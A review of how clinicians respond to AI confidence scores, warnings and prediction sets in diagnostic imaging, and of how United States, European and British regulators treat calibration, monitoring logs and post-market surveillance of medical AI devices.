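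In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI probabilities. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading and did not account for the overlap between the two. On average, the probabilities did not make them more accurate, even though the AI alone outperformed most of them. The probabilities improved accuracy when they were close to 0 or 100% and reduced it when they were in between.

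*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed public data from this line of research to find out who gained from AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own improved more. Among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more. This association doesn't prove that training doctors to judge their own certainty would help them use AI.

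UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial of two other remedies. In the trial, 100 clinicians will estimate the chance of five diagnoses from a patient's history, see an AI prediction and then revise their estimates. Some predictions will give an updated probability, so the clinician doesn't have to calculate it, and some will include a 95% interval. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading. An updated probability could still count the same evidence twice if the AI used the history that the clinician had already considered.

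### When the advice is wrong

Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice show how much influence a good warning would have to counteract. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI gave 14 false negatives and 14 false positives on the test set of 60 mammograms.

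When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, so the AI's error apparently affected where they searched as well as what they concluded. The AI was wrong far more often in this test than a product in use should be, so the figures measure the effect of an AI error, not how often errors occur.

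*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had found a similar effect. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were also affected, but less, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

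Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from an AI model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 *JAMA* study in which Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure with 73.0% accuracy. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding a heat map to explain the biased model's answers reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

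RSNA reports a 2024 study in which chest X-ray readers given wrong AI advice were only 23.6% accurate when the AI marked a region of the image and 26.1% accurate when it showed comparable images from previous cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a better result for heat maps, which cut the share of junior readers' decisions that followed wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. Across the whole group, about one manipulated case in five still misled readers. A heat map may help when it marks a region that plainly contains nothing, and mislead when it marks something plausible.

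### Percentages, flags, sets and refusals

| Display | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Bleed, 62%" | The doctor can compare it with her treatment threshold | She has to know what it measures and whether it is calibrated locally |
| Category | A traffic light | Quick to read | The cut-offs are invisible |
| Warning flag | "Check this result" | The hospital can test the cut-off in advance | It doesn't show how serious the doubt is |
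| Prediction set | "Mole or melanoma" | It names the alternatives to rule out | It doesn't show which is likelier |
| Refusal | "Cannot assess" | There is no answer to over-rely on | The whole case goes back to the clinician |

The clearest comparison of raw numbers with a flag tested an AI agent, not clinicians. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, gave a language-model agent the output of a chest X-ray classifier for 500 patients. The agent could accept each finding or ask for a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. The agent saw either the classifier's probabilities and uncertainty figures or a flag the researchers calculated from them.

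The agent caught 79% of the classifier's errors with the flag, compared with 63% with raw numbers. On the less certain half of the findings, wrong answers that the agent accepted fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, partly because it asked for checks on 84% of these findings instead of 66% and so accepted fewer answers. If all four percentages are shares of the same findings, about 25% of the answers it accepted were wrong with raw numbers and 17% with the flag. The flag improved the agent's choices but created more work for radiologists. Doctors may handle numbers differently from the agent, which is a reason for hospitals to test flags on their own staff.

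Prediction sets give clinicians alternatives to a model's single best answer. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which classified cancers, the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the best answer was wrong. One breast cancer patient's set had three labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that helps determine which drugs will work, and this disagreement pointed to a specific laboratory test before treatment. No clinician used these sets, so we don't know whether they would have improved diagnosis.

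A prediction set is also harder to act on than a calibrated probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set to make decisions isn't well defined. If a set contains both a harmless mole and melanoma, the chance of melanoma might be 16% or 80%, so a doctor who does a biopsy above 20% can't tell from the set whether to do one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical samples reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones.

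When there are only two possible answers, a prediction set that contains both is inconclusive. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests a repeat or confirmatory test for patients with this result. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a model that predicts whether lung cancer will respond to treatment, and stresses that a set with both answers doesn't mean treatment will fail. Its prototype displays probabilities alongside the sets, which seems sensible because they provide complementary information.

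Some doctors would like the software to decline to answer more often. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. A "cannot assess" message suits a scan that fails an input check, because any score for it would be meaningless. The message has to look clearly different from a normal result, or a tired reader may assume that a scan without a flag is normal.

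### What repeated false alarms do to attention

Most alarms are false when anomalies are rare, and people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders in electronic health records. Acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These reminders concerned drugs and routine care, so the exact figures may not carry over to warnings about AI output.

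Alarm fatigue can change which of two detectors helps staff catch more anomalies. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, a sensitive detector raised 585 alarms, of which 90 were true, and a stricter one raised 169, of which 70 were true. If staff act on all of the stricter detector's true alarms, they must act on at least 78% of the sensitive detector's (70 of 90) to catch as many anomalies. About five in six of the sensitive detector's alarms are false. If this lowers the staff's response rate to 60%, they catch 54 anomalies with that detector, compared with 70 with the stricter one. A hospital can estimate the response rate from its log.

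Fang and colleagues likewise warn that loose thresholds can undermine trust and efficiency. A system can limit the damage by interrupting the clinician only for problems that could change the current diagnosis and sending signs of slow drift to the person who reviews the log.

### Help, burden and false assurance

Fang and colleagues argue that without any measure of a model's certainty, clinicians have only their own judgement to go on and tend to trust the model much less. The dermatologists who rejected 90% of the corrections they were offered show how harmful that distrust can be. The traffic-light trial suggests that case-by-case ratings can help doctors spot errors.

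In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of the gullet condition Barrett's oesophagus, wrong AI guidance led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly 16.4% of the time. The examiners tended to be unsure in those cases, and the AI's assessments were often unstable too. Confidence displays might also have helped here, by warning examiners that the AI was no better able to decide than they were, but the study didn't test such a warning.

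Critics' first objection is the extra work. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that doctors must verify every suggestion and rule out the wrong ones, and recommends showing only high-confidence suggestions. This would save time but also hide suspicious findings that had low confidence. In Rezaeian's experiment, readers took longer when scores were low. The delay is a drawback, but doubtful cases deserve more time. Stress rose significantly in the first round that marked the tumour's location, but not in the round that only added probabilities.

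The more serious objection is that AI can make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually raising it. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so the changes might have come from the second look rather than from the AI.

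Evidence from autism diagnosis supports the same worry, but more weakly. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The paper also describes them as significantly more confident with AI, but its p-value of 0.058 is above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that explanations consistently make users feel more secure, which is dangerous when the explanation is misleading.

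The evidence better supports putting a warning on the minority of results that are doubtful than putting a confidence percentage on every result. This evidence is limited because the human studies were small and took place outside patient care. A hospital that adopts either display should record whether clinicians using it correct more errors than they introduce.

### Buying, testing, pausing and retiring a product

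A hospital can use calibration and log evidence before anyone sees a score. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) proposes treating three of a manufacturer's claims as promises: that the scores are reliable, that they are reliable for each intended patient group, and that uncertainty rises when inputs are unfamiliar. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance body and clinical safety officer verify it. The proposed agreement governs how the product is used and doesn't settle legal liability.

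The table applies this idea to four decisions, using the evidence set out in earlier sections.

| Decision | Calibration report | Log summary | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | A plot with patient numbers, from hospitals with similar patients | A sample entry with the raw score, threshold and version | Ask for what is missing, or don't buy |
| Testing locally | Observed frequencies in the hospital's own patients | Failed inputs, missing results and alarm rate during a silent trial | Recalibrate, change the threshold or decline |
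| Pausing | Scores outside limits agreed in advance | A sudden change in flags, overrides or missed disease | Hide the percentage, or stop the software if its answers are also unsafe |
| Retiring | Errors that return after recalibration, or no net benefit | Staff ignore the output, or checking it takes more time than it saves | Withdraw the product and keep the records |

A hospital still needs to test an approved algorithm on its own patients. Health Education England reports that the buyers and academics it interviewed considered certification inadequate evidence for algorithms used in clinical decisions. The reason its April 2023 page gives for local validation still applies: performance can depend strongly on how closely local patients resemble those in the training data. At Würzburg's rate of brain bleeds, a hospital would need about 950 scans to collect the 100 bleeds that a basic calibration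 check requires.

Kelly suggests repeating the checks every year, and also after a software update or a change in patients. A statistically significant rise in calibration error above the level at deployment would count as a breach and lead to recalibration, an investigation or suspension. If significance were the only test, a large hospital would act on trivial changes and a small one would miss serious ones, so the agreement should also name a difference that matters for treatment, such as the earlier limit of 85% bleeds among scans with scores of 70% or more. A yearly check is a minimum, because a broken connection or a faulty update can do harm within a day.

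Professional bodies and accreditors mostly advise hospitals on process. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, local quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. Fang and colleagues write that the American College of Radiology is developing an accreditation process for AI tools, and they want it to include real-time monitoring. Accreditation could give hospitals a reason to read their logs, provided inspectors ask how a department responded to a bad month and not just whether it keeps a log.

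### A department's questions and a patient's

Calibration reports and log summaries describe groups of cases, so they suit questions a department has to answer, such as whether predictions scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time at its own site, whether the threshold produces too many false alarms, and whether radiologists' overrides are usually correct.

A clinician assessing one patient can start from the answers. In the invented month of head scans, for example, about 80% would be a better first estimate than the displayed 90%. She can then check the warnings for her patient's scan, because the 80% may not apply if the patient moved or if the monitoring models' outputs conflict with the result.

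A clinician may have information that the software lacks. If a bright spot also appears on a scan from five years ago, it is much more likely to be calcium than fresh blood, and she should lower her estimate of the probability of fresh blood. If her only other evidence is that the spot looks bright to her too, she should not change her estimate, because the software's score already reflects the brightness.

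## What United States regulators ask for

In American law, the binding duties on manufacturers of diagnostic AI systems concern safety, effectiveness, quality control and the reporting of harm. No general rule requires a manufacturer to show that its system's confidence scores are calibrated, and none requires an anomaly log. Calibration and uncertainty appear mainly in FDA recommendations, and the fullest set was still a draft in October 2026.

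### Law, guidance and discussion papers

| Type of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binds manufacturers and FDA |
| Regulation | Rules on reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Binds manufacturers and, in part, hospitals |
| Special controls | Conditions for one type of device, such as software that prioritises urgent scans | Bind every manufacturer of that type |
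| Final guidance | Advice on planning changes to an AI model in advance | Recommends |
| Draft guidance | Advice of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices | Proposes recommendations |
| Discussion paper | Paper of August 2026 on generative AI devices | Asks questions |

According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the draft listed in the table, "should" in a guidance marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But guidance has more influence in practice, because FDA can ask for more information during a product's review. A company that leaves out something the agency recommends can expect questions and delay.

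FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025. Two large trade associations objected that it partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which covers documents to publish if resources permit (FDA, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*), but the year ended without one. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

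### Which software FDA reviews

Some diagnostic software never reaches FDA. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's history.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
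4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely on them.

A program that looks for bleeds on CT fails the first condition, so it is a device however it presents its answer. Programs that calculate a risk from age, history and recorded test results are harder to classify. Under FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, a risk score for a specific disease was a reason to regulate the software. The revised guidance of January 2026 relaxed this position, so some risk scores can reach doctors without FDA review if they meet the other conditions.

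The change matters because stated risks need calibration more than any other form of output. The FDA reviews software that flags a CT scan, but it may not review software that reports a 10% risk. If it doesn't, the hospital's own comparison of predicted and observed frequencies may be the only independent check on the score.

Companies can also bypass the usual review by other routes. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, describes a pilot called TEMPO in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. The same article reports that Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

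### Calibration in the 2025 draft

The draft covers what a company should send FDA when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. Three of its recommendations concern the calibration of scores:

- The description of the model should explain any calibration of its output. A company that had used Platt scaling, for example, would describe it here.
- Software that predicts a patient's future course "may need" a calibration analysis, among other methods.
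- For a continuous score of disease risk, suitable methods include a calibration plot, a receiver operating characteristic curve and a decision curve.

The last of these is close to the core set that Van Calster and colleagues recommend. But the draft offers the methods as options and sets no limit on acceptable miscalibration. For yes-or-no outputs, it lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios instead. Elsewhere, the FDA uses "calibration" for procedures users must repeat to keep a device working properly, so a company's statement that its product "requires calibration" may have nothing to do with probabilities.

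The recommendations for labelling, which includes the instructions that come with the product, are weaker on calibration. Labels should explain what the output means and give performance with confidence intervals, overall and for important patient groups. The example measures include AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but not calibration. A company could follow these examples and send FDA a calibration plot without showing it to hospitals.

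If a hospital can choose between several thresholds, FDA also recommends that the labelling report performance at each one and explain how users can tell which is in use. Otherwise, a radiologist who works at two hospitals might not know that the same product uses a different threshold at each.

#### Three kinds of uncertainty

The draft recommends including information about the uncertainty of a device's outputs because it helps reviewers interpret those outputs. It suggests measuring the uncertainty with studies of repeatability (the same patient, operator and device) and reproducibility (different operators or devices).

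Suppose a program analyses five heart tracings taken from one patient within a few minutes and gives disease scores of 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is about 3 points, or 5% of the average, which is good repeatability. But if only 30% of patients with scores near 60% have the disease, all five scores are far too high. A repeatability study can't detect this because, as FDA notes, it doesn't measure the true diagnosis.

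The draft guidance recommends that the public summary accompanying most authorisations describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other measures of uncertainty, where applicable. A company could read this as a request for the uncertainty of each patient's result. It could also report only a confidence interval for sensitivity, which describes how precisely a study measured average performance and is the same for every patient. The final guidance would be more useful if regulators asked for these two measures separately.

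#### Testing the people who use it

The FDA asks for evidence about users as well as software. For image software that helps clinicians make decisions, the main test is usually a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. According to Appendix D, a usability evaluation should also show whether users can find, understand and apply the information they receive. A company whose device displays "62%" could therefore test whether doctors understand what the percentage refers to.

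Appendix B warns that explanatory displays can seriously mislead users if the company hasn't designed and tested them well. This is consistent with the heat-map experiments in the last section. The appendix also claims that suitable transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. That is weak support for showing the information, because people can become equally willing to use a device that is wrong.

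### FDA's model summary, and two sets of special controls

The draft ends with a fictional public summary for software that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". FDA offers it as an example of good practice, so it gives some idea of what the agency expects.

The software reports that the disease is likely present, that it is not likely present, or that the tracing fails the quality checks. In the fictional test on 25,000 patients from five health systems, 20% had the disease.

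| | Disease X | No Disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,200 | 3,400 |
| Negative | 800 | 16,600 |

The summary reports a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 55%, each with a confidence interval. It also breaks down sensitivity and predictive value by race, age, recording device and hospital. It explains in plain language that, of 1,000 patients, the software would correctly identify 168 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the other 800.

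The summary contains no calibration result. That is defensible for a product that displays only a category, but the software estimates a likelihood internally, and a company could later display it as a percentage. Readers of the summary would then have no evidence about whether that percentage was right.

The example has other limitations. One of its two criteria for success is that the confidence interval for the predictive value stays above 50%. The software passes at 20% prevalence, but at 5% prevalence the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 21%. The example also compares the new product with an older one using a sensitivity of 87% from the development data, although the independent test gave 84%. And it doesn't report how many tracings failed the quality checks, so readers can't tell how often the software would give no answer.

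Special controls matter more legally because manufacturers have to meet them. Federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 covers software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, including products for brain bleeds. It requires a detailed description of the algorithm, tests of the software on its own, and evidence that it provides effective triage, such as a shorter time before a radiologist reads the scan. Labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail. The controls don't mention calibration, which is unsurprising because the software only has to put scans in a useful order.

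A second regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, covers software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina. It requires sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals. It also sets no calibration requirement, even though the software decides without a specialist reading the images. FDA authorised the first product of this type, IDx-DR, in 2018. IDx-DR returns refer, rescreen in 12 months, or insufficient image quality. It can decline poor photographs but shows no confidence for the results it does give.

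In both cases, the FDA regulates the answer the user sees. This is reasonable as long as manufacturers display only flags and categories. If they add a percentage, a buyer can't assume that the special controls cover it.

### Input checks and monitoring

For anomaly detection, FDA recommends that companies describe any quality checks on incoming data and how those checks suit the intended patients. Appendix C repeats FDA statisticians' advice to recalculate accuracy by counting every case the quality filter rejected as a failure.

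Suppose the filter rejects 50 of 1,000 patients with a disease, and the software finds 855 of the remaining 950. Its sensitivity is 90% if the rejected cases are excluded and 85.5% if they all count as misses. The true loss depends on what happens to the rejected patients. If clinicians repeat the test promptly, counting every rejected case as a miss overstates the loss.

The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring drift, including changes in patient characteristics, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour, as well as faults such as missing values and duplicate records. The plan should describe how the company will correct problems and inform users. FDA reasons that testing before sale may not fully control the risks when a device's surroundings change. Medical Device Network reports the agency's similar view that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks can provide a baseline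 but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic.

Whether a company has to submit such a plan depends on how its product reaches the market:

- **510(k).** FDA generally doesn't require a plan, unless the special controls for that type of device do or other particular circumstances apply.
- **De Novo**, the route for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. FDA may require a plan and make it a special control for later products of the type.
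- **Premarket approval**, the route for the highest-risk devices. A plan may be a condition of approval.

Nearly all AI devices come through the 510(k) route, so submitting a plan before sale is voluntary for most of them. Manufacturers must still manage risks under FDA's quality system rules, which since 2 February 2026 have mostly followed ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems.

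The draft doesn't recommend logging every case in routine use. Its closest recommendation applies only to clinical studies, where it asks companies to record which version of the AI produced each patient's result and suggests collecting this automatically. The version is one field of the log described earlier.

The monitoring in the Disease X example is similarly limited. A site first runs the software for a month to check how it performs on local patients. The software then calculates its own performance every six months and sends an email if the result is outside the expected range. The example doesn't explain how the software would learn which patients had the disease. A fault that began the day after one check could also last nearly six months before the next check.

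### Adverse events and security events

A manufacturer must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if the public needs urgent protection. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries within the same period, normally only to the manufacturer. Reporting malfunctions is voluntary for hospitals.

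These rules work best for events that someone can recognise individually, such as results attached to the wrong patient. They work poorly for a gradual loss of accuracy. In Würzburg, the software missed 20 of 314 bleeds. If its miss rate doubled, it would miss about 20 more, and each would look like an error that users already expect. People would notice the increase only if they counted the errors and compared the total with the number of scans.

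Miscalibration is harder still to report. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a manufacturer specified that findings scored at 90% should be right at least 85% of the time, a fall to 80% could count as a malfunction. Without such a specification, it is much easier to argue that the software is working normally. A hospital that wants miscalibration to have consequences should get the limit in writing when it buys the product.

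Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must provide updates, supply a list of the software components and have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities. FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices detect and log security events.

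The 2025 draft also covers threats specific to AI, such as altered training data and inputs designed to fool the model. FDA recommends at least feeding the device malformed data and hiring testers to try to break in. It also suggests anomaly detection and digital fingerprints to protect data. A security log could help investigators find out who changed a scan or a threshold, but it does not replace an anomaly log.

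### Changing a model after sale

Once monitoring finds a problem, the manufacturer may want to recalibrate the scores or retrain the model. Some corrections need no new FDA authorisation, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires it. The manufacturer can arrange for such changes in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan with the original product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

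Recalibration fits this arrangement well. A manufacturer might plan to correct its bleed scores at each hospital with a new intercept and slope. The plan could require testing the correction on later scans from the same hospital, and allow release only if the observed-to-expected ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1. It would also need to require enough cases to test that limit reliably. With 100 bleeds, chance alone could move the ratio by about 20% in either direction, so the test would often reject a good correction. With 400 bleeds, chance could move it by about 10%, but finding that many at Würzburg's prevalence would take nearly 3,800 scans.

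The plan should also cover the threshold, because recalibration can change the diagnosis as well as the displayed number. If recalibration lowers a patient's score from 35% to 25% while the threshold stays at 30%, the software will no longer flag her.

Change control plans are optional, and a company that has one must still report harm. A plan covers only the changes the company foresaw. In the earlier heart example, the guideline change altered the definition of the disease, and a plan limited to recalibration wouldn't authorise a new intended use.

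### The federal rule on health-record software

A separate federal rule covers decision support in electronic health records, including tools that FDA doesn't regulate. The federal health-IT office (ONC) finalised the rule in December 2023, and its requirements for predictive tools took effect at the start of 2025. They apply to developers of federally certified record systems, which most American hospitals use.

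The record system must give users access to facts about each predictive tool that the developer supplies, including its intended use, its inputs, how the developer tested it outside the original data, its measured performance, and how often anyone rechecks its validity. A hospital would have needed much the same information to judge the Epic Sepsis Model.

The rule requires disclosure but not good performance, and it doesn't require developers to report calibration, so a developer could comply by giving only an AUROC. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider reduction in its certification rules. Hospitals should therefore check whether the requirements still apply before relying on them, and should put the same questions in the purchase contract either way.

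### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

No company can test a language model on every question users might ask, and the 2025 draft barely addresses this problem. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence, so manufacturers' obligations stay the same. The page also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses.

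It is still the most direct treatment of calibration in any of these documents. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the proposals. FDA would evaluate a device somewhat as medicine evaluates a doctor, first with standardised tests, then in realistic clinical conditions, and then through continued checks in use. The amount of evidence would depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how independently the device acts, which ranges from a cardiovascular risk score to software that starts treatment by itself.

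#### False confidence as a safety failure

The standardised tests would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device. One of the three safety elements is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral". Under this element, false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.

This is a significant shift from the 2025 draft, which treats calibration as one statistical method among several. Here a device could fail on safety for expressing too much certainty, even if its overall accuracy was high. That would matter for current models such as GPT-6 Sol, which gave confident answers to unanswerable exam questions.

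Other elements would prevent a company from passing by making its device refuse everything. The element on staying within scope treats excessive refusal as a failure, and the element on emergencies penalises both too much and too little escalation. A device that sent every patient with a headache to hospital would therefore do badly on the emergencies element, even though it would miss no bleeds.

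Two of the general principles would also improve calibration tests. Companies would have to set their methods and pass marks before testing, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. They would also have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, not the underlying language model alone. Changing the prompt can greatly alter how often a model recognises unanswerable questions, so good results for the underlying model can't replace a test of the product.

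FDA gives audit logs a much smaller role. It raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file through which language model developers could give the agency information for device makers to refer to in their applications. The suggested contents include the availability of audit logs, the origin of the training data, and commitments to announce updates. The proposal would not require device makers or hospitals to keep logs. Innolitics also notes FDA's own concern that model developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

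#### Less testing before sale in return for more monitoring

The question likely to matter most is whether FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, lists three forms of monitoring under consideration: repeating the standardised tests, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance.

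Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly for accepting more monitoring after sale in exchange for less testing before it. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can cost more than a small company can afford. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, including those caused by a supplier changing the language model without warning. Innolitics would benefit from a change that brings more products to market, but its argument about changes after testing is sound, and the faults found through hospital logs at Bern and Mayo Clinic support it.

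The main drawback is that patients use the device while the evidence accumulates. Suppose answers with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time. A monitor needs about 85 such answers with confirmed diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By then about 17 patients will have received a confident wrong answer, roughly twice as many as the score implied. That may be acceptable for a tool that suggests routine blood tests, but it would be hard to defend for one that rules out strokes, especially if the true diagnoses take months to arrive.

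The trade therefore makes most sense where errors are reversible, outcomes are known quickly and the manufacturer has agreed in advance when to stop. The FDA would also have to enforce the monitoring, because a promise to collect data after sale is of little use if nobody reviews the data.

Lawyers who deal with the agency doubt that it will go far in this direction. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that earlier guidance allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to make up for some uncertainty beforehand, but that FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a more basic objection from some legal experts, who question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

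Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a commentary published the next day, describes the paper as a useful signal of FDA's direction but not a commitment. According to Taylor, drafting guidance on generative AI is on FDA's priority list for fiscal 2027. Until that guidance exists, companies have to use the ordinary regulatory routes. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, which FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what the product does, so the safety of its decisions doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own certainty.

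## What European and British regulators ask for

European law will soon go further than American law on logs, but not on calibration. From 2 August 2028, most new diagnostic AI systems sold in the European Union must be able to record events automatically. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its device regulations explicitly require findings scored at 90% to be right about 90% of the time. Great Britain has neither rule, though manufacturers there must monitor how their products perform in use.

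### Which laws apply, and who checks

Software that looks for brain bleeds on a CT scan is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. Software that analyses samples from the body, such as a program that finds cancer on tissue slides, comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), also of 2017. The AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to either regulation. Under the Act, the manufacturer is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer".

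In the EU, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk level hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The EU has no central agency that reviews devices as FDA does in the United States. Under the MDR, software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so it needs a notified body. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

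Whether a device needs a notified body also determines whether the AI Act's strictest rules apply to it. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of joint EU guidance, most AI devices that need one are "high-risk" AI systems, though this label doesn't change their class under medical device law.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, the notified body checks the Act's technical requirements as part of the device assessment, so a manufacturer doesn't need two separate assessments. A body already approved for medical devices can do this for now, but it must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, warns in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that these bodies may need a completely new approval.

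### What device law already requires

The MDR requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. If a product displays a confidence score such as "62%", a notified body could reasonably ask for a calibration plot under this rule, but it is not required to.

The IVDR is more specific about clinical performance. Its examples of what a manufacturer should show include sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, but not the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The calibrators mentioned in the IVDR are reference materials for laboratory instruments.

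Both regulations require evidence from patients as well as technical tests. For a bleed detector, the manufacturer must show that the finding matters clinically, that the software processes scans correctly, and that its output is accurate in the intended patients. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a company selling AI for cancer pathology must therefore already demonstrate clinical validity and safety over the product's lifetime.

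After sale, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system to collect data on how the device performs. It must update a safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died or their health deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. The limit is two days for a serious threat to public health.

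#### Reporting a trend

European device law also addresses gradual decline in a device's performance, which the American reporting rules handle poorly. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't individually serious if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. They must specify the expected rate of incidents and the method of comparison in advance. The IVDR also requires them to report a significant rise in wrong results compared with the device's stated performance.

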